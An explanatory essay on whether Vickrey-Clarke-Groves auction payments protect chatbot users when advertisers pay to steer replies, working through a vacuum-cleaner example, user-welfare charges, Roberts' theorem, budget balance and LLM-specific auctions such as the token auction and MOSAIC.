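# Can truthful auction payments stop advertisers from steering a chatbot against its users?

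## What VCG payments guarantee and what advertisers could buy from a chatbot

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a rule for choosing one outcome on behalf of several parties who know their own preferences and may lie about them. Each party reports how much every possible outcome would be worth to it. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each party for the loss its presence causes the others. With these charges, no party can do better than to report its real values. Three economists developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. Facebook, Twitter and Google have all since used a version of it at some point to sell positions for sponsored links (Singh and de Raaij, 2026, *The VCG Mechanism*, Harvard course notes). Researchers now propose related auctions to sell influence over what a chatbot writes.

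A user might ask a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy for a small flat with a cat. Two manufacturers would each pay to steer the reply toward their own product. One sells an expensive robot that works badly on cat hair, and the other sells a decent cordless model that costs more than the user needs to spend. The user has not bid and probably does not know there is an auction. VCG payments can give both manufacturers a reason to bid honestly, but that does not establish whether the payments help the user.

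### One reply for everybody

A language model answers a question like this one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives the example of a model that, after the words "Mechanism Design for", puts 80% on "Large" and 20% on "Generative". Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete reply gives the probability of that reply, so the model also defines a distribution over whole replies. The reference model is the language model without advertiser influence. Steering means changing the probabilities of its possible replies in an advertiser's favour. For example, the reference model might recommend the robot to one user in twenty, and a steered model to nearly all users.

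On a search page, the auctioneer sells slots. One advertiser gets the top slot, another gets the one below, and the ordinary results appear alongside. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging format for chatbots in which the sponsored content goes inside the generated response. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) argues that auctions for fixed slots suit such fluid text poorly. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024), advertisers pay to shift the model's output towards their own preferences rather than to buy an item.

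The chatbot gives one reply, which is the same for the user and for every advertiser, whether the advertiser won or lost. Economists call something shared in this way a public good. A bridge is an example, because a town builds it in one place for everyone, including residents who wanted it elsewhere. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) compares the combined output of several advertisers' models to a public project that benefits each advertiser to a different degree.

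So an advertiser has a value for every possible reply, including replies that never mention it and replies that praise its rival. Sometimes advertisers' values are compatible. Duetting and Zuo imagine an airline and a beach resort that both want to reach someone searching for holidays in Hawaii, and a single sentence can sell both the flight and the hotel. The vacuum manufacturers are a harder case because the user will buy at most one vacuum. Advertisers' aims can also conflict with the user's, and Soumalias and colleagues assume that they generally do.

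### The rule and why it works

Write $v_i(x)$ for what reply $x$ is really worth to advertiser $i$, in money, and $\hat v_i(x)$ for what the advertiser reports. The theory assumes a quasilinear bidder, meaning one that maximises value received minus money paid:

$$u_i = v_i(x) - p_i$$

For such a bidder a dollar of payment exactly cancels a dollar of value, and there is no budget or target return to worry about. A mechanism is truthful if reporting $\hat v_i = v_i$ leaves each bidder at least as well off as any other report would, whatever the others report. (The technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, and some authors write "strategyproof".)

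VCG has two parts. The choice rule picks the reply with the highest total reported value:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_i \hat v_i(x)$$

The payment rule charges bidder $i$ the difference between the best total the other bidders could have had without $i$ and the total they actually get:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)$$

The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. Substitute the payment into the bidder's net gain and rearrange:

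$$u_i = \Big[\, v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*) \Big] \;-\; \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x)$$

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so bidder $i$ cannot affect it. The bracket is $i$'s true value plus everyone else's reported value, and $i$'s report changes it only by changing which reply wins. Bidder $i$ therefore wants the reply that makes the bracket largest to win. The choice rule picks that reply if $i$ reports truthfully, so any other report either leaves the bracket the same or makes it smaller.

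This argument holds even if the other bidders are dishonest and $i$ knows nothing about them, but it does require the auction to find the true maximum. That is hard when the candidates are all the replies a model could write, and Soumalias and colleagues built their own auction, MOSAIC, partly to get around this problem.

The payment formula grew out of William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. For the sale of a single object by sealed bids, Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay the second-highest bid. If two bidders value the object at 7 and 3, the first wins and pays 3, which is the value the second loses because the first took part. Bidding below one's value cannot lower the price one pays and can only lose a worthwhile purchase, while bidding above it can only add wins at a loss. Vickrey assumed that bidders do not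 collude, and he saw a practical advantage in each bidder needing to work out only what the object is worth to them, without guessing what others will bid.

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) applied truthful payments to shared outcomes. A group has to choose one quantity of a good that all its members will share, and each member is tempted to understate how much they want it and let the others pay. Clarke splits each person's bill into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part depends on the other people's reports and on a cost share set in advance, so nobody can change their own fixed part by misreporting. The variable part covers the change from the quantity the group would have chosen without that person's report to the quantity it chooses with it. The price of each extra unit is its cost minus what everyone else said they would pay for it. A chatbot's reply resembles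 this case much more than it resembles Vickrey's single object.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) describes a firm whose head allocates resources among divisions based on reports from the division managers, who may gain by sending false information. Groves proposed giving each manager their own division's profit plus the expected profit of all the other divisions, minus a constant. Each manager's total then rises and falls with the profit of the whole firm, so the report that is best for the firm is also best for the manager. The whole firm's profit corresponds to the bracketed term in the proof above.

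Brown University's lecture notes *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) show that truth-telling is optimal under any payment that equals some function of the other bidders' reports minus their total reported value at the chosen outcome. Setting that function to zero would mean paying the bidders, which no advertising platform wants to do. The Clarke pivot rule sets it to the others' best total in $i$'s absence, which gives the formula above. Under this rule, no bidder receives money from the auction as long as nobody has a negative value for any outcome.

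### What happens to the user

The vacuum cleaner example can be worked through with three possible replies and some invented dollar values. Reply A, the unsponsored one, recommends a cheap corded machine that neither advertiser makes. Reply B recommends advertiser 1's robot, and reply C recommends advertiser 2's cordless model.

| Reply | User | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 2 | Advertisers' total | Total with the user |
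|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsponsored) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B (robot) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| C (cordless) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Suppose the auction counts only the advertisers' values. Reply B wins with a total of 8. Without advertiser 1, reply C would have won with a total of 5. Advertiser 2 gets nothing from reply B, so advertiser 1 pays 5 − 0 = 5. Advertiser 2 pays nothing because reply B would have won without it.

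Both advertisers do best by reporting their true values. Advertiser 1 truthfully reports 8, pays 5 for reply B, and gains 3. If it reported 100, it would still get reply B for 5. If it reported 4, Advertiser 2 would win and Advertiser 1 would gain nothing. Advertiser 2 could win only by reporting more than 8, and it would then pay 8 for a reply worth 5 to it.

The user's value, meanwhile, falls from 10 to 1. Advertiser 1's net gain of 3, the platform's revenue of 5 and the user's 1 add up to 9, which is less than the total of 10 without advertising. Reply C would have produced a total of 12, and an auction that counted the user equally would have chosen it. As the theorem guarantees, the mechanism chose the reply with the highest total value to the parties it counts, but it does not count the user.

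The problem is just as bad when the auction sells probabilities instead of finished replies. Suppose the reference model gives reply A 90% of the time and replies B and C 5% each, so the user's expected value is 9.4. The advertisers' expected total is an average of 0, 8 and 5, weighted by the probability of each reply, so it is largest when the model always gives reply B. Keeping the model close to the reference model requires something in addition to VCG payments, such as a penalty for moving away from it.

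A small change to the example shows how narrowly the payment works. Let reply B also run down the cordless model, so that it costs advertiser 2 a loss of 2. The totals are now 6 for reply B and 5 for reply C, and reply B still wins. Advertiser 1's bill rises to 5 − (−2) = 7. The mechanism charges advertiser 1 for the damage to its rival, dollar for dollar, because the rival reported it. The user's loss of 9 adds nothing to the bill. (Advertiser 2 ends up at −2 here, though it would have suffered the same loss had it stayed out of the auction.)

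The VCG payment covers a bidder's effects on the other bidders. In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), it is the reduction in the other bidders' "bid-welfare", the sum of the winning bids, each weighted by the chance of a click. Auction theorists often describe the payment as the externality a bidder imposes on the others, which can make the rule sound more protective than it is. In ordinary economic usage, an externality is an effect on someone outside the transaction, which for an auction means someone whose values it does not count.

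The term "welfare" can also mislead. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful by Omission*, present a truthful mechanism for placing advertisements inside an assistant's answer and prove that it achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. They define welfare as the advertisers' total click value, so the result does not guarantee anything about how well users are served. Users count only through their clicks, and a click on a bad recommendation counts as much as a click on a good one. The definition is reasonable for their purpose, and their mechanism works even if the platform fixes the answer before bidding starts, which limits how much an advertiser could distort it.

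The theorem sets no limit on how much the user can lose. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single item for sale. As in Vickrey's auction, the bidder with the highest private value wins and pays the second-highest bid, but each bidder's victory also affects outsiders, which the bidder ignores. Nothing bounds that effect, so the winner's private value plus the harm to outsiders can be arbitrarily negative. The paper's examples include advertisements for scam medicines. In the vacuum case, if the user's value for reply B were −1,000 instead of 1, the robot would still win and advertiser 1 would still pay 5.

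Their toy case and the one here both leave out the platform's own reasons to care about users, who may stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice. A real platform might well refuse to run reply B, but not because of the payment rule.

### Three things "honest" could mean

In auction theory, "truthful" describes bids, but readers naturally apply the word to the chatbot, which causes much of the confusion in this area. At least three things could go right or wrong when an advertiser steers a reply.

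- **The bid is honest.** The advertiser reports what each reply is really worth to it. VCG secures this, given quasilinear bidders who do not collude.
- **The reply is accurate.** What the chatbot tells the user is true. VCG has no bearing on this. An advertiser that would earn 8 from a false claim about cat hair can report 8 with complete honesty.
- **The reply serves the user.** The advice is good for the person who asked. Accuracy helps but does not settle it. Reply B could consist entirely of true sentences about the robot's battery and its quiet motor, and never mention that a machine at a quarter of the price would do the job better.

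Honest bidding does not make a good reply more likely. If advertiser 1 had mistakenly reported 4, reply C would have won, the user would have had 7 instead of 1, and the three parties together would have gained 12 instead of 9. One can easily construct other cases where a mistaken bid hurts the user. The guarantee ties the outcome to what the bidders want, and whether that is good for users depends on how closely the bidders' aims match theirs. An advertiser whose product is the best answer has aims close to the user's, but advertiser 1 does not.

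The theorem still does what Vickrey, Clarke and Groves designed it to do, but protecting users requires either adding something to the auction or preventing it from influencing the chatbot's answer. People who think about the problem tend to settle on one of three approaches.

Some would charge advertisers for the harm by adding user welfare to the total that the auction maximises. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) similarly adds the model's organic content to its welfare objective and admits only advertisements that raise the total. Others would use outside checks instead of auction payments, such as the audits and penalties that Parker and colleagues propose, because advertisers who bid truthfully can still buy harmful replies. The remaining option is to keep paid influence out of the answer and sell advertising space next to it, which is the rule OpenAI states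 for ChatGPT.

All three camps can accept the proof, but they disagree about how strongly advertisers can steer a model, whether anyone can measure the user's loss well enough to put it in a formula, whether real advertisers bid as quasilinear bidders do, and whether a platform that earns 5 would give enough weight to the user's loss of 9.

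## The case for payments: charge advertisers for the harm to the user

In the vacuum cleaner auction, advertiser 1 paid nothing for the 9 dollars of harm it did to the user, because the total did not include that harm. The obvious fix is for the platform to estimate how much each reply is worth to the user, add that estimate to the advertisers' reported values and run the same mechanism as before.

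### Adding a user term

Let $U(x)$ be the platform's figure for how good reply $x$ is for the user, in dollars, and let $w$ be the weight the platform gives it. The choice rule becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\, w\,U(x) + \sum_i \hat v_i(x) \Big]$$

and advertiser $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_x \Big[\, w\,U(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) \Big] - \Big[\, w\,U(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*) \Big].$$

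The earlier proof still works with the user term added to the bracket. Advertiser $i$'s net gain is its own true value plus the user term plus its rivals' reports, minus a term it cannot affect. If $i$ reports truthfully, the choice rule maximises the sum of the first three terms. The only requirement is that $U$ must not depend on the bids. If the platform took a high bid as a sign of a good product and raised $U$, advertisers could gain by exaggerating.

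Truth-telling is optimal under VCG whatever the other bidders report, so it remains optimal for advertisers even when $U$, which stands in for the user, is a badly fitted statistical model. But errors in $U$ take away the user's protection.

The payment is easier to read when split in two. Write $y$ for the reply that would have won without advertiser $i$:

$$p_i = w\,\big[U(y) - U(x^*)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\hat v_j(y) - \hat v_j(x^*)\big]$$

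The first part is the user's weighted loss from advertiser $i$'s presence, and the rest is the rivals' loss. Economists call a charge like the first part a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It makes whoever harms outsiders pay for the harm, which gives them a reason to weigh it like any other cost.

At $w = 1$, the totals in the vacuum example are 10 for reply A (unsponsored), 9 for reply B (the robot) and 12 for reply C (the cordless model), so C wins. Without advertiser 2, reply A would have won and the user would have had 10 instead of 7. Advertiser 2 therefore pays 3, equal to the user's loss, and keeps a gain of 2. Advertiser 1 pays nothing.

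The bill also responds to the product. If advertiser 2 cut its price so that reply C was worth 9 to the user, it would pay only 1. If the recommendation was better for the user than reply A, it would pay nothing at all. (That is a good incentive for advertisers and an awkward one for the platform, which would earn nothing from the most useful advertisement.)

With a general weight $w$, the totals are $10w$ for A, $w + 8$ for B and $7w + 5$ for C. Reply B wins when $w$ is below 0.5, C wins between 0.5 and 5/3, and A wins above 5/3. A higher weight never leaves the user with a worse reply, as measured by $U$. Suppose $x$ wins at weight $w$ and $x'$ wins at a higher weight $w'$. At the weight where it wins, each reply has a total at least as high as the other's, and adding those two inequalities gives $(w' - w)(U(x') - U(x)) \geq 0$. But any of the three replies can win, depending on $w$, so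 whoever chooses $w$ has a lot of influence over which reply the user gets.

The best argument for this approach is that it guarantees a limit on the user's loss. The winning reply must have at least as high a total as the unsponsored one, so if advertisers get nothing from the unsponsored reply, the user loses at most the advertisers' combined value for the winning reply, divided by $w$. An auction that leaves the user out has no such limit. With a user term at $w = 1$, a reply B worth −1,000 to the user would win only if advertiser 1 valued it at more than 1,012.

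### User costs in search and display advertising

The idea is much older than chatbots. Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad auction design and user experience*, applied it to the generalised second-price auction, the format search engines commonly used, in which each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the next-ranked advertiser. They subtracted the cost of each advertisement's effect on users from its bid and ranked advertisers by the result. They could not guarantee honest bids, because truthful bidding is not generally optimal in that format. They proved that at least one equilibrium (a set of bids in which no advertiser would gain by changing only its own) achieves the highest possible welfare, including the cost to users.

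VCG needs even less adjustment. In *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) note that it "directly applies" once user costs are included in the total, and that it still maximises welfare if bidders are quasilinear. They cite this ease as one reason auction theorists have given user costs so little attention.

Stourm and Bax (2017), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, worked out how such a charge would affect everyone's profits. They studied auctions for a single display slot on a web page, where annoying advertisements often work better because people notice them. They cite a study of Yahoo's mobile news stream in which the quarter of advertisements with the highest click-through rates had the largest share of highly offensive ones. An auction decided only by bids will tend to pick annoying advertisements, since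 those are worth more to advertisers.

In their design, the platform estimates a hidden cost $z_i$ for each advertisement and subtracts it from the bid. The highest adjusted bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest adjusted bid plus its own hidden cost. The auction excludes any advertiser whose bid does not cover its hidden cost. This is the single-slot case of VCG with a user term.

Stourm and Bax illustrate the design with ten advertisers, whose values and costs they drew at random from a model in which more valuable advertisements tend to be more annoying. Advertiser 1 has the highest value, 6.04, and a hidden cost of 2.20. Advertiser 6 has a value of only 4.50, but people quite like its advertisement, so its cost is −0.09. Its adjusted bid, value minus cost, is 4.59, the highest of the ten. Advertiser 3 has a value of 5.13 and a cost of 5.07, so its adjusted bid is close to zero.

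| | Ordinary second-price auction | Auction with hidden costs |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 6 |
| Price paid | 5.57 | 3.75 |
| Platform's later loss from annoyance | 2.20 | −0.09 |
| Platform's revenue after that loss | 3.37 | 3.84 |
| Winner's profit | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Viewers, the platform and the winning advertiser all do better. But the platform's immediate income falls from 5.57 to 3.75, and it gains overall only because viewers stay longer in future. A platform that doubted its estimates or needed the money this quarter might not switch.

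Advertisers as a group do not always gain either. If annoyance is proportional to value, the same advertiser wins as before and pays more. In other cases, advertisers gain if enough of them compete and the adjusted bids are more spread out than the original ones. In one version of the model, where the average adjusted bid is one standard deviation below zero, they need about 12 bidders to gain. Stourm and Bax compare that number with the average of 6 bidders in a sample of roughly 83,500 auctions on Microsoft's exchange, and recommend the charge for slots that consistently attract many bidders.

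However, I would not apply this example directly to chatbots, because $z_i$ is the platform's lost future revenue, not the viewer's own loss.

 

Users notice at once when a banner is irritating, but someone who buys the robot on a chatbot's advice may blame the manufacturer and keep using the chatbot. The platform then loses no revenue, so a charge based on its lost revenue would be zero even though the user has lost 9.

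Parker and colleagues reach the same allocation with a penalty after the sale. They prove that if a bidder in a VCG auction expects to pay a penalty equal to the harm its win does to outsiders, its best bid is its own value minus that harm. If its win benefits outsiders, an equal reward leads it to add the benefit to its bid. Because bidders make these adjustments themselves, the auction picks the outcome that is best for bidders and outsiders together.

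### What other truthful rules could do

Adding a number to a total is a rather blunt way to look after somebody, and a platform might hope for a cleverer rule that protects users better and still makes honest bidding optimal. Roberts' theorem, which Kevin Roberts proved in 1979, leaves little room for one. It concerns affine maximisers, which are rules that choose

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_i \lambda_i \hat v_i(x) + \kappa(x)\Big]$$

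where each $\lambda_i$ is a fixed non-negative weight on a bidder and $\kappa(x)$ is a fixed bonus or handicap for each outcome. Plain VCG sets every $\lambda_i$ to 1 and $\kappa$ to zero. The auction with a user term sets $\kappa(x) = w\,U(x)$. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* uses the value of organic content in a similar way, to derive a minimum bid that does not depend on what anyone offers.

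*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) states the theorem for quasilinear bidders choosing from a finite list of at least three outcomes. Each bidder's value for each outcome can be any real number, and every outcome must win under some set of values. Under these conditions, payments can make only affine maximisers truthful. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) explicitly states that the rule must also be deterministic, and extends the result to some non-quasilinear bidders.

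So where the theorem applies, user welfare can enter a truthful auction only through numbers fixed before the bids arrive. This excludes, for example, a rule that gives the user the most helpful reply worth at least 5 to the advertisers in total, or the unsponsored reply if there is none. In the vacuum example, this rule would choose reply C, and no bid for reply B, however high, could change that. The rule is therefore not an affine maximiser, and no payments can make it truthful if advertisers can have any values.

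The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If each manufacturer cares only about its own reply, the same rule is truthful with a flat price of 5 for the winner. Limits on the size of values can also allow truthful rules that are not affine maximisers. Mishra and Sen give an example with two bidders, three outcomes and all values between 0 and 1. They rule out such exceptions for rules that treat all outcomes alike, but a platform that prefers good replies to bad ones does not treat them alike. The theorem also covers only deterministic rules, so it excludes a chatbot that draws its reply at random unless each whole distribution counts as an outcome, and there are infinitely many distributions. The theorem is a good reason to start with a user term, but it gives less reason to stop looking for other rules.

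### What a perfect user term still allows

Suppose the platform knows $U$ exactly, sets $w = 1$ and receives honest bids. Now let advertiser 1's value for reply B rise from 8 to 12, perhaps because the robot's profit margin rose. Reply B wins because its total is now 13, while reply C's is still 12. Advertiser 1 pays 12 − 1 = 11, the sum of the 5 that advertiser 2 loses and the 6 that the user loses compared with reply C. This leaves advertiser 1 with a gain of 1. The user gets the bad recommendation, worth 1 instead of 10.

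The auction has met its own standard, because this reply gives a higher total than any other would. The 11 dollars would more than cover the user's loss of 9, but they go to the platform.

The platform could have stopped this by banning every reply worth less than 5 to the user before bidding opened. VCG on the remaining replies would be just as truthful, and Reply C would win at a price of 3, with a total of 12 instead of 13. Most display platforms rely on bans, but Stourm and Bax object that advertisers will go right up to the platform's limit if annoyance sells, and that some platforms have too little control over advertisements to enforce a limit. A charge gives advertisers a reason to make their advertisements less annoying even when they are already within the limit.

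These are good objections to relying only on bans, but they do not show that advertisers should be able to pay to cause any harm. Bans and charges work well together. A ban seems better where a dollar figure for the harm would be mostly guesswork or where the harm is very serious, as with the scam medicines in Parker and colleagues' examples. A charge makes more sense where the user is steered to a decent vacuum cleaner instead of a slightly better one.

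A second gap appears when several advertisers want the same reply. Suppose the airline and the beach resort both want to promote Hawaii, and a reply promoting both is worth 6 to each of them and 5 to the user, who would get 10 from the unsponsored reply. The sponsored reply wins by 17 to 10, and it would still win by 11 to 10 if either advertiser were absent. Since neither advertiser changes the outcome, neither pays anything, and the user loses 5. The choice is efficient, but the payments no longer resemble a tax on harm. Stourm and Bax's design avoids the problem because it auctions only one slot and can charge the advertiser that wins it.

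### Whether the user should pay or be paid

One could also let the user bid. Suppose the advertisers are again at 8 and 5, and the user truthfully reports 10, 1 and 7 for the three replies. Reply C wins, as it did with the user term. But she is now a bidder, so under Clarke's rule she must pay for her effect on the others, even though she only asked a question about vacuum cleaners. Without her, reply B would have won for advertiser 1, and the advertisers' total would have been 8. With her it is 5, so she pays 3 for displacing advertiser 1 and is left with 4.

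| Arrangement | Reply | User | Platform | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Auction ignores the user | B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Platform adds a user term | C | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| User bids and pays Clarke's charge | C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| User has a right to reply A or better | C | 12 | −2 | 2 |

The last three arrangements lead to the same reply and the same total of 12, but they differ in who has the right to decide what the chatbot says. Clarke's charge starts from the reply the advertisers would choose without the user, and she has to pay to move away from it. I find that starting point hard to defend, since without her there would be no question to answer.

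Parker and colleagues also raise practical objections to user bidding. Bidding puts people with less money at a disadvantage, and people cannot judge whether a message deserves their attention until they have given it, and sometimes not even then. The user asked about vacuum cleaners because she did not know which was best, so she cannot report 10, 1 and 7.

The last row of the table gives her the opposite right, to be at least as well off as with the unsponsored reply. Guaranteeing this costs the platform money. According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), every truthful mechanism that always picks the efficient outcome must use Groves payments, so her bill must equal some function of the advertisers' reports minus their total value for the chosen reply. If she valued reply A at 100, A would win, the advertisers would get nothing, and she would be worse off than promised if that function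 were above zero. Because the function cannot depend on her report, it cannot be above zero in the actual case either. The platform must therefore pay her at least 5 when reply C wins. It collects only 3 from advertiser 2, so it loses at least 2.

Giving the user advertiser 2's payment does not work if her own report determines it. She could claim that reply A was worth 11.90 to her. Reply C would still win, but advertiser 2's payment would rise from 3 to 4.90, and she would receive the extra 1.90.

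This is an instance of a general problem. Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that, when bidders can have any values, no mechanism can be truthful, always choose the efficient outcome and have payments that sum to zero. Nath and Sandholm (2016) show in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* that any deterministic, truthful and balanced rule that treats all outcomes alike must have at least one "sink" agent, whose report has no effect on the choice and who receives the others' payments. If everyone knows how values are distributed, a mechanism can balance its budget under a weaker form of truthfulness, in which honesty is the best policy on average as long as the others are honest too. But some participants may then expect to lose by joining, which is a problem for a chatbot because its users can leave.

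*The Pollution Effect* (2011) made an earlier case for compensation in advertising. It proposes a "pollution tax" on irrelevant search advertisements, which teach people to ignore the whole advertising section, and argues that the other advertisers should be compensated for the lost attention, but it offers no compensation to the searchers.

For a chatbot, the user could be the sink. The platform would estimate $U$ without asking her, run the auction with the user term, and pass the advertisers' money on to her. In the vacuum example she would receive 3 along with reply C, which brings her back to 10. The budget would balance, and advertisers would still bid truthfully because it makes no difference to them where their money goes. In the Hawaii example she would still get no compensation, because no advertiser pays.

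The platform would also earn nothing, so it would want to keep a share, and every dollar it kept would come out of the user's compensation. Paying people for bad recommendations might attract some who ask questions only to collect the money. The platform would also have to estimate $U$ from something the user could not profitably manipulate. If it used her complaints, for example, she would have a reason to complain more.

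## Auctions designed for LLM replies and how each represents the user

The vacuum example had three possible replies and a known value for each. A real language model can write more replies than anyone could list, and their values are not known in advance. Since 2023, researchers have designed several auctions to handle this. Most use some proxy for the user, but it rarely measures how good the reply is for them.

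### The token auction

The earliest of these designs, which Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2023, builds a text one token at a time instead of working with whole replies. Each advertiser submits its own language model, which writes the text the advertiser would like to see, and bids a single number. For each token of the joint text, the auction combines the models' probabilities, giving higher bidders more weight, and draws a token from the result.

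There are two ways to combine the models' probabilities. The linear rule averages them, while the log-linear rule averages their logarithms and rescales. Suppose advertiser 1's model puts 90% on "robot" and 10% on "cordless", advertiser 2's puts 20% and 80%, and advertiser 1 bids three times as much. The linear rule gives "robot" a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%, and the log-linear rule gives it about 79%.

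A language model's probabilities do not show what its owner would pay for different ones. If an advertiser's model splits two tokens 60/40, it is unclear whether the advertiser would prefer 50/50 or 80/20. Dütting and colleagues therefore rely only on undisputed comparisons, and require that a higher bid never move the text away from what the bidder wants. The linear rule meets this requirement, unlike the log-linear rule. For rules that meet it, they construct a counterpart of Vickrey's second price, based on the bid at which the chosen token would switch to one the advertiser likes better.

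This calculation leaves out the user. That matters less in the intended setting, a space already reserved for commercial text, such as a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort. If the same auction were used to generate a chatbot's whole answer, only the advertisers' models would shape it.

Soumalias and colleagues raise three objections. An advertiser might pay for every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via", then lose the auction for the next token, which should have been its name. Advertisers also pay more as the text gets longer. Finally, the auction is easy to manipulate if advertisers can misrepresent their models. For example, an advertiser whose model gives "robot" a 90% probability can report 100% and pull the average further toward that word with the same bid. Dütting and colleagues had considered such manipulation implausible in practice.

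Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* that repeated bidding slows the reply, that a model writing advertisements as it replies may invent claims, and that advertisers may see users' private questions.

### MOSAIC: choosing among finished replies

Soumalias and colleagues' own auction, MOSAIC, works with complete replies. Advertisers report a value for each candidate, which the paper calls a reward. The platform wants high rewards without moving far from what the reference model would have written. If $\pi$ is the distribution over replies that the platform chooses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the objective is

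$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i r_i(y)\Big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows as the steered model favours replies that the reference model rarely gives. The platform chooses $\tau$, which acts as a price on that movement. The best distribution is

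$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big).$$

In the vacuum example, the reference model gives reply A (unsponsored) 90% of the time and replies B (the robot) and C (the cordless model) 5% each. The advertisers' total values are 0, 8 and 5. The results for three values of $\tau$ are:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
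| No advertising | 90% | 5% | 5% | 9.40 |
| τ = 10 | 82% | 10% | 8% | 8.86 |
| τ = 4 | 62% | 26% | 12% | 7.33 |
| τ = 1 | 1% | 95% | 5% | 1.33 |

A high $\tau$ protects the user well here because the reference model usually gives the reply she likes best. But reply C is worth 7 to her and reply B is worth 1, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between them because the reference model gives each a 5% probability.

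Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ exactly for a real chatbot, because that requires summing a term for every reply the model could write. Ordinary VCG can make lying profitable when it relies on an approximation, even a good one, so Soumalias and colleagues reject it.

Suppose a fourth reply, D, recommends both vacuums and is worth 4.50 to each advertiser, so its total of 9 beats reply B's 8. The platform has time to examine only two replies, and it shortlists those with the highest single reported value. With honest reports, the shortlist is B (8) and C (5), reply B wins, and advertiser 2 gets nothing. If advertiser 2 instead claims that reply D is worth 6 to it, D makes the shortlist and wins. Advertiser 2 then pays 8 − 4.50 = 3.50 for a reply that is really worth 4.50 to it, so it gains 1 by lying.

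MOSAIC avoids this by separating the search from the reported rewards:

1. The platform generates a set of candidate replies. It uses the reference model with an added instruction to try to mention each advertiser, followed by a short description that the advertiser has supplied.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for every candidate.
3. The platform adds up the rewards for each candidate and divides by $\tau$. It then adds $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{gen}})$, where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution that produced the candidates. This marks down replies that the instruction made more common.
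4. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, and the platform draws one reply.

As the number of candidates grows, this procedure approaches $\pi^*$. It would also do so without the instruction, but much more slowly, because the reference model hardly ever mentions a particular brand on its own.

### MOSAIC's payment is a VCG payment

For a fixed set of candidates, the payments Soumalias and colleagues propose are VCG payments, although they derive them from a general theorem by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet and present them as an alternative to VCG.

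Let $q_j$ be the probability that MOSAIC would choose candidate $j$ if every reward were zero, let $R_j$ be the candidate's total reported reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the distribution that MOSAIC's softmax produces. Expanding the logarithms shows that for any distribution $\pi$ over the candidates,

$$\sum_j \pi_j R_j - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| q) = \tau \log \sum_j q_j e^{R_j/\tau} - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \hat\pi).$$

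The left side is the platform's objective, restricted to the candidates. On the right, only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it disappears when $\pi = \hat\pi$. So the softmax maximises the restricted objective exactly, and the maximum is

$$F(R) = \tau \log \sum_j q_j e^{R_j/\tau}.$$

Under MOSAIC's payment rule, an honest advertiser's expected net gain is

$$U_i = F(R) - F(R_{-i}),$$

where $R_{-i}$ leaves out advertiser $i$'s rewards. In other words, each advertiser keeps the rise it causes in the maximised objective. Subtracting this from its expected reward gives its payment:

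$$p_i = F(R_{-i}) - \Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi \| q)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary VCG payment, except that the other participants include a silent one whose value for a distribution is $-\tau$ times its KL divergence. This silent participant plays the same role as the platform's user term. MOSAIC is truthful because it finds the exact optimum over a short menu that the reported rewards cannot change, whereas an approximate VCG auction may not be truthful.

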